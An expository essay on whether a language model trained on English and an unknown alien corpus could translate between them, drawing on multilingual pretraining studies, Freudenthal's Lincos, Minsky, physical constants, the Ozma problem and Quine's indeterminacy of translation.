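# Whether a capable model would hold one ontology that makes any two languages about the same world translatable

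## The question: two languages, one world and no dictionary

Unsupervised translation is the task of learning to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. The learner has no dictionaries, bilingual web pages or other parallel data, meaning text paired with its translation. The best-known piece of parallel data is the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts and helped Jean-François Champollion read hieroglyphs in the 1820s. Most research on unsupervised translation concerns pairs of human languages. The problem is harder when the speakers of one language share nothing with humans except the universe they live in.

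cubefox (2024), a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum LessWrong, put that version in a question that the site lists with *cubefox's Shortform*. Astronomers detect a binary radio signal from a star system many light years away. It contains a huge body of text in an alien language, "Alienese", about as large as the text on which OpenAI trained its model GPT-4. OpenAI has not published that size, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a leaked figure of about 13 trillion tokens, computer code included. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Our World in Data (2025) measures training data by its distinct examples, counting each once however often the model sees it. If the leaked figure counts the same way, the alien message would fill something like a hundred million books.

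Engineers then train a single language model on the alien text together with English. Nobody on Earth reads Alienese, and no document links it to any human language. Could the model translate? (Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, had raised a closely related problem in 2020, with Klingon as the unknown language.)

The optimistic answer starts from the fact that both languages describe the same world. Alien chemists presumably have a word for hydrogen, and alien mathematicians a word for the number two. Each of these words has the same referent as ours, meaning that it picks out the same thing or kind in the world. A referent that both languages very probably have a word for is an anchor. The argument goes that a capable enough model would represent the world through one set of things, kinds and relations (one ontology) and use it for text in both languages. It would translate by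 representing a sentence from one language in this ontology and then expressing the same thought in the other language. A commenter wrote that this "arguably means aliens don't have alien ontologies" in reply to a forum thread that Blee-Goldman opened about a paper on the geometry that different text models share.

### Why fluency in two languages is not yet translation

A language model of this kind learns by predicting the next token. Given "water is made of oxygen and", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "hydrogen" becomes a little more probable next time. For a text of tokens w₁, w₂, … the quantity to minimise is the loss

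L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

which is low when the model gives high probability to what the writer wrote. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this teaches spelling, then grammar, then a good deal about the subjects of the text, since a predictor that has picked up some chemistry will do better on chemistry textbooks. To write, the model draws a token from its own predictions, appends it and repeats. None of this requires an engineer who understands the language. The actual next token is already there in the text, so the procedure should work on Alienese as it does on English.

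But the same procedure doesn't require the model to link the two languages. Every document in the imagined training set is in either a human language, such as English, or Alienese, never both. The total loss is therefore a sum, L(human) + L(Alienese), and a model could in principle minimise it while working as two separate predictors, with the first few tokens of a document determining which one runs. Such a model would write faultless English and Alienese without any connection between "hydrogen" and the Alienese word for it. Real networks have limited capacity, and storing the facts of chemistry once takes less of it than storing them twice, so training may well favour a shared representation. But that is a further claim about how training turns out, and fluency alone doesn't establish it.

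People who speak two languages can usually translate between them, but they have the help of grounding, a link between words and something outside text, such as images, measurements or action. A child who grows up with English and German hears "dog" and "Hund" in the presence of the same animal. Grounding can largely replace a dictionary, because two words linked to the same animal are also linked to each other. The model in the thought experiment has only text, so it can't connect words this way.

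cubefox suggests asking for the translation with a suitably built prompt. The prompt announces a document that contains accurate translations into English, gives a passage of Alienese as the original, and stops at the point where the English should begin. A model that has seen French and Chinese passages laid out this way will have learned the format. Still, no training document ever continued a passage of Alienese with its English translation, so the loss leaves the correct continuation open and the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate correctly. It might also produce a smooth English paragraph about something else, and a reader without Alienese would have a hard time telling.

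Experiments on human and artificial languages show that a model can be fluent in two languages and still translate poorly between them. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages without deliberately including translations, and saved a copy after every 185 million tokens. By 9.5 billion tokens, the model ranked the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one over 90% of the time in each of six European languages. It began to translate words that share no tokens with their equivalents only at around 11 billion. At the end of training it got 32.1% of single-word translations right on average, though some translated text had accidentally got into the training data.

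*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) describes a more artificial case, in which the two "languages" were sets of sentence templates with no tokens in common, used to state facts about people, cities and years. One model answered perfectly within each language. When it had learned a fact in one language and had to complete it in the other, it was still perfect on years but not on cities. The model had the help of identical names for people and cities in both languages, which it would not have with Alienese.

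### Four claims inside the optimistic answer

The argument from one world to one translation needs four things to be true:

1. Common referents exist. Aliens and humans have words for some of the same things, and for enough of them.
2. The two bodies of text contain enough information to match those words, without grounding and without parallel data.
3. A trained model represents the common referents once, for both languages, rather than twice.
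4. Someone can get the model to state the match, in English that a person can use.

These can fail separately. Two civilisations might both write at length about hydrogen while the patterns in their texts fit several incompatible dictionaries equally well. Or the texts might in principle be enough to identify the right dictionary, but ordinary training might still produce the double predictor described above. The model might even hold one set of concepts but answer every request for a translation with something plausible and made up. The claim about ontology would then be true, but the astronomers would still have no reliable translation.

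Translation also depends less on a shared ontology (one set of internal concepts that the model uses for both languages) than the optimistic answer suggests. A model could translate perfectly well with two separate sets of concepts and a learned conversion between them, so successful translation would be evidence of a shared ontology but not proof.

A controlled experiment on human languages suggests how the last two claims can diverge. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English plus French, German or Spanish, once with ordinary web text and once without the documents they had identified as mixing languages, about 2% of the total. They scored translations with BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Removing the mixed-language documents lowered the average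 score from 22.3 to 9.8, but scores on reasoning and comprehension tests within each language hardly changed.

Filtering the text weakened the model's internal matching of sentences across languages less than its matching of single words. Shao and colleagues checked whether the pattern of numbers that encodes a sentence in the model was closest to the pattern for its translation in the other language. In the middle of the network it was 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the model with unfiltered text. For single words the figure dropped from 68.7% to 55.1%. When asked for German, the filtered model produced it in only 43.6% of a sample of outputs and mostly wrote English instead. The model therefore had much of the correspondence between sentences even though it often could not answer in the right language.

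### Three grades of translation

"Translatable" covers at least three different achievements, and a good deal of disagreement about Alienese comes from running them together.

Word-for-word translation replaces a word with a single word of the same meaning, as with English "field" and German "Feld", a pair from the prompts that Körner and colleagues used. The right word can still depend on context, since their list accepts both the verb "tanzen" and the noun "Tanz" for "dance". If every word in two languages could be translated this way in both directions, their ontologies would coincide, since each language would have a word for every kind that the other names.

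A paraphrase combines several words that the target language already has. German "vorgestern" has no everyday one-word equivalent in modern English, but "the day before yesterday" means the same thing. Two languages can divide the world differently and still be translatable into each other by paraphrase, as long as speakers of each can build the other's kinds out of their own. But a paraphrase can lose some of the meaning. The filtered model of Shao and colleagues rendered a sentence about a man who is a hero to "his kids and his wife" with the German for "his family and his wife", which keeps most of the sense but no longer mentions the children. Anyone who claims that two languages are translatable by paraphrase therefore has to say how much loss is acceptable.

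Explanation is needed when the target language lacks the means even for a paraphrase. Suppose someone wants to tell a contemporary of Cicero, in Latin, that a battery supplies nine volts. The translator would first have to describe electric charge and the work it takes to move it, perhaps starting from lightning and rubbed amber, then coin Latin terms for these, and only then translate the sentence. The new terms extend the Roman's Latin. Calling two languages mutually translatable at this grade means that speakers of each could learn the other's concepts. This claim is much weaker than the first, and a person could accept it while expecting any direct translation of Alienese to be hopeless.

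The claim about ontology weakens as more words need explanation. If every word has a one-word counterpart, a single set of concepts serves both languages. If much of Alienese needs explanation, the model may hold many concepts, some found only in English text, some only in Alienese, and a limited number in both. One could still call that a single ontology because one model contains it, but we could infer little from that label about how aliens and humans see the world, and most of the practical work of translation would be explanation.

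How directly one language translates into another can also vary from term to term. "Hydrogen" might translate as a single word, while the name of an alien ceremony might take three pages to explain.

### Why human languages are a poor test

This question is hard to settle with English and Chinese. As cubefox points out, large collections of human text are full of parallel data, and nobody can reliably filter all of it out.

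Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, measured how much translated text was in the training data of PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters whose developers had not set out to include translations. They found over 30 million translated sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages, although only 0.34% of the stretches of text they examined contained such a pair. The count is a lower bound, because they looked only at pairs with English and their method could not detect anything shorter than a sentence, such as a single word followed by its translation. The number of stretches with translations rose almost in proportion to the amount of ordinary text in a language, with a correlation of 0.94. This makes experiments difficult, because a language with enough text to make a model fluent will generally come with translations too. Shao and colleagues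 identified everyday sources of translations, including doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings.

Pairing sentences with their translations helps a lot, at least for small models. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text with some Indonesian and Chinese. When the Indonesian came without translations, the model scored 2.4 BLEU from English into Indonesian, no better than a model without the extra text. When each sentence appeared next to its English translation, the score was 22. When the same sentences and translations were included but shuffled apart, it fell to 2.0. From Indonesian into English, however, the shuffled version reached 14.7, so the model could make some use of matching content even when nothing marked which sentences matched.

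Removing the translations would still leave everything else that human languages have in common. Körner and colleagues found that their model first learned the word pairs with identical spelling, and that shared letters sometimes caused errors, as when it translated German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as French "irréparable". Alienese would have no cognates, borrowed words, or familiar numerals or place names. English and Chinese writers also describe the same bodies, crops and wars, even without a common language, whereas speakers of Alienese may have no hands, mothers or moon. One exchange under cubefox's question was about whether a model could find the Alienese word for something as ordinary as "fruit".

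For these reasons, a success with human languages overstates the prospects for Alienese. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the experiments were small. Shao and colleagues used 60 billion tokens per language and models of 1.35 billion parameters. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 used about two hundred times as much text and had over a thousand times as many parameters. Qorib and colleagues had less than five gigabytes of text in each added language, too little to say much about a model that is fluent in both languages. In the PaLM study, removing the detected translation pairs lowered the scores of one-billion-parameter models by 7.4 BLEU when they translated from widely used languages into English without examples. At eight billion parameters, the loss shrank to roughly 2 to 3 BLEU in several tests. Larger models may need translations less, or they may be better at using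 the ones the filter missed, and with human text it is very difficult to tell which.

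## The case that physics, mathematics and biology supply common referents

Any anchors between Alienese and English have to come from the universe their speakers share. One person who replied to cubefox's question argues that this universe supplies enough of them. Mathematics works the same way for every conceivable being, and any sufficiently advanced species will almost certainly know about hydrogen, the other elements and the fundamental constants of physics. Everything else can then be described using these anchors. For example, a scene can be described as a grid of pixels, and an apple can be described by starting from elements and working up through molecules and DNA.

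The argument, which philosophers call "one world, one science", is much older than language models, and the astronomer Carl Sagan was its best-known advocate. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post on a critical paper by the philosopher André Kukla, sets out the steps. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, so human and alien science will overlap somewhere, and the overlap gives the two sides enough common ground to start communicating. Few people deny the premise about the laws. The dispute is mostly over whether the sciences would overlap, and how much of the rest of a language anyone could work out from a small overlap.

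### Languages designed for strangers

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language for radio messages to beings who know no human language and to whom nobody can point anything out. He published it as a book in 1960 and summarized it for general readers in *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980).

The first lessons are in arithmetic. He imagined sending four dots, an unknown signal he wrote as POF, two dots, a second unknown signal RIK, and then six dots. Most people read this as "4 plus 2 equals 6". But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums of the same form won't help, because a + b = c is true exactly when a = c − b is, so both readings fit every example. To avoid this, he began with sentences with only one unknown word, such as "4 RIK 4", and brought in POF once the meaning of RIK was clear.

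To teach time, the sender next transmits an unknown word DUR, a long dash, the word for "equals", another unknown word SEC, and a number. After several dashes of different lengths, the receiver should notice that the number grows in proportion to the dash and conclude that SEC is a unit of time. To introduce human behaviour, the sender transmits a kind of radio play in which characters named Ha and Hi set each other sums and call the answers right or wrong. From many such scenes, a listener is supposed to learn the words for saying, knowing, promising and being polite. Distance is defined as the delay of a message between two speakers. A formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits then fixes the human unit of length precisely.

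By his own account, Freudenthal needed several hundred pages for about two hundred words of Lincos, not counting mathematical and logical terms. He planned a second volume but, according to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (2026), he never published it and probably never wrote it. Latronico, who has also written on the project, notes that no message in Lincos ever travelled through space. Lincos is therefore a detailed plan that has never been tested on an alien reader.

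Lincos relies on receivers who already know the mathematics. A schoolteacher is in the opposite position, as Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) observes, because the pupils know the language but not the mathematics. Lincos also relies on a few signals that illustrate their own meaning, such as four dots for the number four and a two-second dash for a duration of two seconds. Every other word in Lincos is an arbitrary label that gets its meaning, directly or indirectly, from examples built on these signals.

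In 1990, Carl DeVito, a mathematician, and Richard Oehrle, a linguist, proposed a language that starts from chemistry as well as counting. They assumed correspondents who know the chemical elements, know that a pure substance melts and boils at definite temperatures, and understand how gases behave. From such facts, the two sides could work out each other's units, such as the gram and the degree, and then exchange measurements. DeVito's later book, *Science, Seti, and Mathematics*, is more careful about how universal the starting point is. He thinks that our large moon, our evolutionary history and our reliance on sight have all influenced human mathematics, which he compares to music and art. He still thinks mathematics is easier to communicate to a distant society than music or art, because it tends to become useful.

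### Why arithmetic might be hard to avoid

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that any intelligent species that counts would very probably do so in a way we would recognise, though he began by calling his own arguments very weak.

His first principle, economics, is that any mind has limited space, time and materials, so it needs compact ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to remember which procedures worked. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a quadrillion. A mind that didn't group features into objects would never meet the same situation twice, so it could never learn from experience. If he is right, Alienese should have something like nouns for things, verbs for changes, and a way to put one description inside another.

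The second principle, sparseness, holds that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. Minsky had tried to list all possible computer programs in order of size, as Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at the first few thousand. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. A machine that did something similar to counting, but not identical, would be far more complicated and so would appear much later in the list.

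Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number, their difference, 6, would have to be zero, and 4 + 5 would have to be 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but a herder can't keep track of animals with it. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is unthinkably complicated, so any mind that searches through simple ideas first will arrive at the same arithmetic.

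A few thousand machines in one formalism are a small sample, and nobody knows whether evolution reaches ideas in anything like that order. This hardly matters for whole numbers, since it is hard to picture a species that builds radio transmitters but can't count, but it matters a great deal for richer concepts such as objects, causes and goals. Minsky suspected that these were isolated in the same way, but he had no experiment to show it. He accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, and that introspection is a bad guide to where. For example, standing on two feet feels simple to us because we are unaware of the complicated machinery that does it.

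Minsky applied the idea to meaning as well. Two people might use "green" in ways that never visibly conflict and still mean different things by it. He answered that one of the two meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, so both people will have learned the simpler one. The philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that incompatible translations can fit all the evidence directly challenges that answer.

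### From a mass ratio to an apple

The following example uses invented Alienese to illustrate what a patient decoder could do with the text. It is not meant to describe what happens inside a language model.

Suppose the aliens write numbers using place value and eight digit symbols, as we do with ten. The hundred million books include tables of sums. A decoder can match the eight unknown symbols to the values 0 to 7 in 8! = 40,320 ways, or twice that if the reading direction is unknown. A computer can test each match on thousands of sums, and a wrong match will make most of them false, so the decoder can find the right one and read Alienese numerals.

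Most numbers in physics depend on the choice of units. A proton, the positively charged particle in the nucleus of an atom, has a mass of about 1.67262 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, and no alien uses kilograms. But in the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, the units cancel:

(1.67262 × 10⁻²⁷ kg) / (9.10938 × 10⁻³¹ kg) ≈ 1836.15.

Aliens who measure mass in multiples of some local seed get the same proton-to-electron mass ratio as we do, which is about 3454.116 in base eight. The decoder searches for this number. If the aliens never printed it, the decoder has to divide the entries in their tables of constants by one another.

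A single match is weak evidence because the library is so large. A random number agrees with 1836.15 in all six digits only two or three times in a million, but the library contains far more than a million numbers, so many will match by chance. The decoder therefore needs to find several constants together. The neutron is 1838.68 times as heavy as the electron, and the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is 206.77 times as heavy. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137.036. If all of these appear in the same few books, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

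Now the words. Suppose two unfamiliar words keep appearing beside 3454.116. Elsewhere they occur together, one of each, in the description of the first item in a list of about a hundred. The natural guess is that they mean "proton" and "electron", and that the first item is hydrogen. To make this guess, the decoder must have worked out how Alienese says that one thing is so many times as heavy as another, and tables of sums don't supply that. Hydrogen offers a check. Its wavelengths λ follow the formula

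1/λ = R (1/n² − 1/m²),

where n and m are whole numbers, with m the larger, and R is the Rydberg constant, which Freudenthal also wanted to use. The wavelength for n = 2, m = 3 is exactly 5.4 times the one for n = 1, m = 2 according to this formula, whatever unit of length the aliens use.

The other elements can be identified by their position in the list, which gives the number of protons, and by their masses. A carbon atom has about 12 times the mass of a hydrogen atom, and an oxygen atom about 16 times. Molecules can then be identified by their formulas. Water is two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen, and a chemistry textbook will contain thousands of other formulas. The technical shelves of a library would probably hold all the information described so far.

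To reach the apple, the chain needs facts that the text may not contain. Apples and pears are both mostly water, with some sugars, cellulose and malic acid. Telling them apart by molecules alone takes a DNA sequence hundreds of millions of letters long and a reader who could work out which organism grows from it. Human writers seldom describe apples this way. They write that apples are red or green, grow on trees and go well in pies. An Alienese word for some local fruit will likewise occur in recipes, songs and complaints about prices, whose writers had no reason to mention its molecules. A table of nutrients might connect a few foods to chemistry, but most everyday nouns will have no such link. If neither language contained any microphysics or advanced mathematics, as the exchange about "fruit" under cubefox's question went on to suppose, there would be no chain, and the decoder would have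 to rely on how people use the word.

### The Pioneer plaque and an alien library

Most proposals for contact involve messages designed to be decoded. The most famous example is the plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1972 and 1973. One corner shows the hydrogen atom in two states. When hydrogen passes from one to the other, it emits a radio wave about 21 centimetres long. Sagan and Frank Drake, who designed the plaque, used that wavelength as a unit of length and the wave's period as a unit of time. The binary number 8 beside the figure of a woman gives her height as 8 × 21 = 168 centimetres. Fourteen lines show the directions of pulsars, stars that emit regular radio pulses, and give each pulsar's period in the hydrogen unit of time.

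A radio signal can carry pictures too. In 1974 the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message of 1,679 bits. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, a receiver has only two rectangular layouts to try, apart from a single line, and one of them gives a picture. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story cited in the reply to cubefox, makes a much stronger claim. According to a summary that LessWrong reposted, a huge team of cryptographers and physicists could deduce something like Galileo's law of gravity from one or two frames of a picture.

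An alien library lacks nearly all of this help. The thought experiment provides only text, with no drawings or dashes of measurable length, and the Alienese digit for four doesn't look like four of anything, just as our "4" doesn't. A few signs still illustrate their own meaning. For example, the fifth item in a numbered list is labelled with the sign for five, whatever that sign looks like. But the writers were addressing readers who already knew Alienese and shared their world, so they will have left out what everyone knew. Freudenthal made his messages as easy to decode as he could, and contrasted them with military codes, whose makers want them to be hard to decode. Ordinary prose lies somewhere between, since nobody wrote it with a decoder in mind. Alienese also differs somewhat from the case Minsky defended, because he expected conversation to succeed only if the aliens were motivated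 to cooperate.

The library offers quantity instead. Important facts of chemistry will appear thousands of times in different words, and if the aliens teach their young from books, there will be primers full of easy worked sums. A Lincos message gives a few carefully chosen examples of each word, while the library might contain millions of unplanned examples of the word for "hydrogen". That should be plenty for a decoder to find numerals and physical constants, because it can check guesses about them by calculation, but it can't rule out wrong guesses about most other words this way.

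### What natural selection adds

Biology might supply common referents closer to daily life than protons are. Natural selection operates on any planet where things reproduce, pass on their features with some variation, and differ in how many descendants they leave. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) that complex life elsewhere will also have evolved this way, so we can predict a good deal about how alien animals behave.

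On this view, some kinds are close to guaranteed. Selection requires offspring. Death is nearly as certain, since accidents happen everywhere and resources run out. Predators are a little less certain, but a living body stores energy and useful materials, and taking another organism's store often requires less effort than building one's own, so some lineage will probably do it. An article in The Conversation adds kinship, calling it implausible that a species that reproduces biologically would have no concepts for telling relatives from strangers.

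The evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many cases in *Life's Solution* (2003). For instance, octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. The Conversation mentions wings, and birds in isolated New Zealand that behave as mammals do elsewhere. But all these examples come from one planet and one family tree. Octopuses and humans share a distant ancestor and some of the genes that control how eyes develop.

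Stephen Jay Gould drew the opposite lesson from fossils in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He thought that if the history of life were rewound by half a billion years and run again, it would produce a different set of animals, very likely without humans. This disagreement matters less for translation than it seems to, because Conway Morris's cases are mostly about functions, such as seeing and flying, while Gould's contingency applies most strongly to particular lineages and materials. Heredity requires some store of information, which needn't be DNA. Fruit depends on even more, since it requires rooted plants that feed sugar to moving animals in return for carrying their seeds. Life on Earth existed for over three billion years before flowering plants spread, some 130 million years ago, and an alien biosphere might never evolve this arrangement.

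So "offspring", "death" and "predator" are good candidates for anchors, while "DNA" and "fruit" are poor ones. But even the good candidates are harder to find in a text than hydrogen is. No number helps identify predators the way 1836.15, the proton-to-electron mass ratio, helps identify hydrogen. A decoder would have to recognise the word from its context: the thing kills, others flee from it, and parents warn their young about it. That description also fits an epidemic or an enemy army. The boundaries of functional kinds can also be unclear. For example, aliens that reproduce by splitting in two may not distinguish parent from offspring.

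### Would alien scientists ask the same questions?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985) that beings who share a world need not share a science. He held that science arises from the interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so their bodies, societies and culture help determine what it contains. He thought that intelligent beings need not develop science at all, and that if they do, we must presume theirs is as inaccessible to us as the science of our own remote future. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he wrote that alien science would deal with the same world as ours but differ in how it formulates its results, which subjects it takes up and which concepts it uses.

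*Science is indeed special* (Keaton 2017) describes a cold planet whose microscopic inhabitants can see a single photon and feel a single atom. They experience only sudden jumps, so they don't think of time as flowing. *Do aliens do physics?*, by the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026), raises the possibility of alien technology arising without any theoretical understanding. Human physics also has different formulations. One can calculate the path of a thrown ball from forces, as Newton did, or by finding the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary. Both methods give the same answer, but the second doesn't need the concept of force. A civilisation that had only used the second might have no word for force.

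Kukla's objection doesn't require aliens to have strange concepts. Nobody knows all the truths of science, so two civilisations might each know a different selection. Let X be the hypothesis that human and alien science don't overlap, and S the hypothesis that they share some content. They can't both be true, so p(X) + p(S) ≤ 1. Kukla thinks we have no grounds for any particular value of p(X). If so, we can't call S probable, because that would commit us to a low value for p(X).

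The weak point in Kukla's argument is the claim that we have no grounds. That might be true if we knew only that the aliens were intelligent, but we also know that they sent a huge digital text across many light years by radio. DeVito notes that radio telescopes can only find societies that are able to send radio signals. Kukla replies that organisms could evolve the ability to emit radio waves without knowing any physics. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* grants this for the basic elements of radio but argues that sending messages between the stars is different. The blog post also argues that a science which makes accurate predictions must capture some of the world's real structure. It adds that modern physics covers every scale from the very small to the very large, so any alien science would deal with objects on a scale that ours also covers.

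Hydrogen is an especially likely common referent. About nine in ten atoms in the universe are hydrogen, and it emits radio waves at a wavelength that good receivers pick up from all over the sky. Even Whiteson's engineers without theories would probably have a name for a light gas that burns. The beings on Keaton's planet might lack our continuous time, but they can feel single atoms, so they would have little trouble counting them.

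Rescher's objection is stronger against the later part of the argument, which builds the rest of the translation on the anchors. A translator might easily match "hydrogen", "seven" and "water", then find that the next thousand terms of alien physics belong to questions nobody on Earth has asked. The Conversation is hopeful that different descriptions of the same laws should in principle be equivalent. Perhaps they are, but somebody still has to discover the equivalence, and it took physicists about a century to do so for descriptions based on forces and on action.

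### Left, right and beta decay

Two civilisations could also have the same concepts and still be unable to match their words for them. Martin Gardner described the standard example in *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964) and named it the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, an early radio search for aliens. Suppose we have learned to talk with a distant species but can't send pictures or refer to any object that we can both see. The problem is how to explain which side we call left.

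A small version of the difficulty arises in arithmetic, where a text that contained only additions could never reveal which numbers were positive. Reversing every sign in a true sum, such as 2 + 3 = 5, gives another true sum, −2 − 3 = −5. A single multiplication would settle the question, because 2 × 3 = 6 is true and (−2) × (−3) = −6 is false. This is why, as Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* remarks, positive and negative numbers, unlike left and right, have a meaning prior to any convention.

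Most of physics resembles the additions. Gravity, electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, work the same way in a mirror, so any true description of an experiment with them stays true if we swap "left" and "right" throughout. Ask Mathematician's *If you are talking to a distant alien* (2012) points out that we could describe a human hand in complete detail without conveying whether it was left or right. Magnets don't solve the problem. A current in a wire turns a compass needle to a definite side, but the aliens would have to know which end of the needle we call north, and we can't explain that without referring to Earth or using another rule about left and right. *The Ozma Problem* (2020) reports the claim that experiments with currents, polarised light and gyroscopes also fail to convey the difference, but that beta decay, a form of radioactivity,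 can convey it.

Beta decay involves the weak nuclear force, which does distinguish left from right, a property physicists call parity violation. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment reported in 1957. They cooled radioactive cobalt-60 almost to absolute zero in a magnetic field, so that the nuclei lined up, and found that more electrons came out at one end than at the other. We could ask the aliens to repeat this with a coil of wire around the cobalt. Someone looking in the direction that most of the electrons leave the cobalt will see the electrons in the coil move clockwise. That defines "clockwise", and "left" and "right" follow from it. Richard Feynman discussed the problem in a lecture a few years later. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* notes that ten years earlier he might only have been able to say that no known law of physics distinguished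 left from right.

But if the aliens are made of antimatter, in which particles have the opposite charge, the same instructions produce the mirror image, and the aliens will take our left for right. The mass ratio can't help us detect this, because an antiproton is also 1836.15 times as heavy as an antielectron. *How to Tell Matter From Antimatter* (Paschos, 2020) explains that the weak force also allows us to distinguish the two. For instance, an unstable particle called the long-lived neutral kaon produces slightly more antielectrons than electrons when it decays, so we can tell the aliens that our atoms contain the one it produces less often.

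Two Alienese dictionaries that differ only in swapping "left" and "right" could therefore both fit every sentence in a very large library. A single report of the cobalt experiment would show a decoder which one is correct, provided that the aliens had done the experiment and described the directions. A good star catalogue would also show this. The aliens' star is close enough for radio contact, so both civilisations may well observe some of the same pulsars, which a decoder could identify by the ratios of their periods. If an Alienese astronomer recorded that three of these pulsars, seen from a fourth, lie in clockwise order, a human astronomer could check which dictionary makes the record true. Gardner's rules exclude such shared objects, but cubefox's thought experiment does not.

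## The case that the evidence never fixes a single translation

Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that most of a language offers no test as decisive as the cobalt experiment. Two people could write translation manuals that both fit everything its speakers say or would say in any circumstances, yet give incompatible English translations of countless sentences. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. If he is right, more than one translation of Alienese would fit all the evidence, and no library, however large, would rule out all but one.

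### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language no outsider has ever learned, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether people agree. This requires knowing the words for yes and no. If the answers keep being "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and the answer they usually give is probably yes.

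These tests give the linguist evidence of what Quine called a sentence's stimulus meaning, which has an affirmative and a negative part. A stimulation, such as the pattern of light that reaches a speaker's eyes over a few seconds, belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning if the speaker would dissent from the sentence after some other stimulation but then assent to it after this one. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way, with assent and dissent exchanged. Quine used stimulations instead of rabbits in the definition because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning, so the linguist can translate one sentence as the other with only the ordinary risk of error.

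The method works best for sentences like "Red", where people looking at the same scene agree. It fails for "Bachelor", since whether someone assents when they see a man's face depends on what they already know about him.

Even for "Gavagai", translating the whole sentence doesn't settle what the word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, and so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. The same stimulations would prompt assent whichever of these the word applies to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and at a stage. The linguist would have to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, using a local phrase that also needs translating. If the phrase means "is the same as", a yes suggests that gavagais are rabbits. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", the same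 yes fits rabbit stages.

To get any further, the linguist has to guess which pieces of the language correspond to English words, plural endings and the verb "to be". Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. Nobody can translate an infinite number of sentences without them, but they go beyond what the speakers' behaviour supports. He concluded that two complete sets of hypotheses could both fit all of that behaviour, because each could compensate for its reading of one word in its readings of others.

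### Words, sentences and scientific theories

The rabbit example shows only that the evidence doesn't settle which things a word picks out, which philosophers call the inscrutability of reference. Both translations of the whole sentence are still true in the same situations, since a rabbit part is in view exactly when a rabbit is. Quine also made a stronger claim about whole sentences, that two translation manuals could translate the same sentence into two English sentences, one true and the other false, provided that no stimulation would encourage assent to either.

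Quine gave no worked example of two such manuals, explaining that a second would require someone to repeat the entire work of translation. The philosopher Gerald Massey later proposed a second manual that takes much less work. He starts with an ordinary manual, translates every simple sentence as its negation, swaps "and" and "or", and assumes that people utter sentences to reject them. If the aliens assert "hydrogen is light and it burns" under the ordinary manual, they reject "hydrogen is not light or it does not burn" under the new one. The manuals translate every sentence differently but attribute the same beliefs to the aliens, so the second looks more like an odd notation than a rival account of those beliefs.

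Hilary Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) gives an example that is harder to dismiss. It describes extraterrestrials with advanced mathematics who reject the axiom of choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even an infinite collection. Most human mathematicians accept the axiom. Putnam thought it would be wrong to call the aliens simply mistaken, because a culture could do equally well with a mathematics that conflicts with it. A translator could render the aliens' word as "set", in which case they deny something we believe, or as some other sort of collection, in which case they may have said something true about that sort of collection. The texts might give no reason to prefer either translation. However, the example depends on infinite sets, which are much more abstract than rabbits or even hydrogen.

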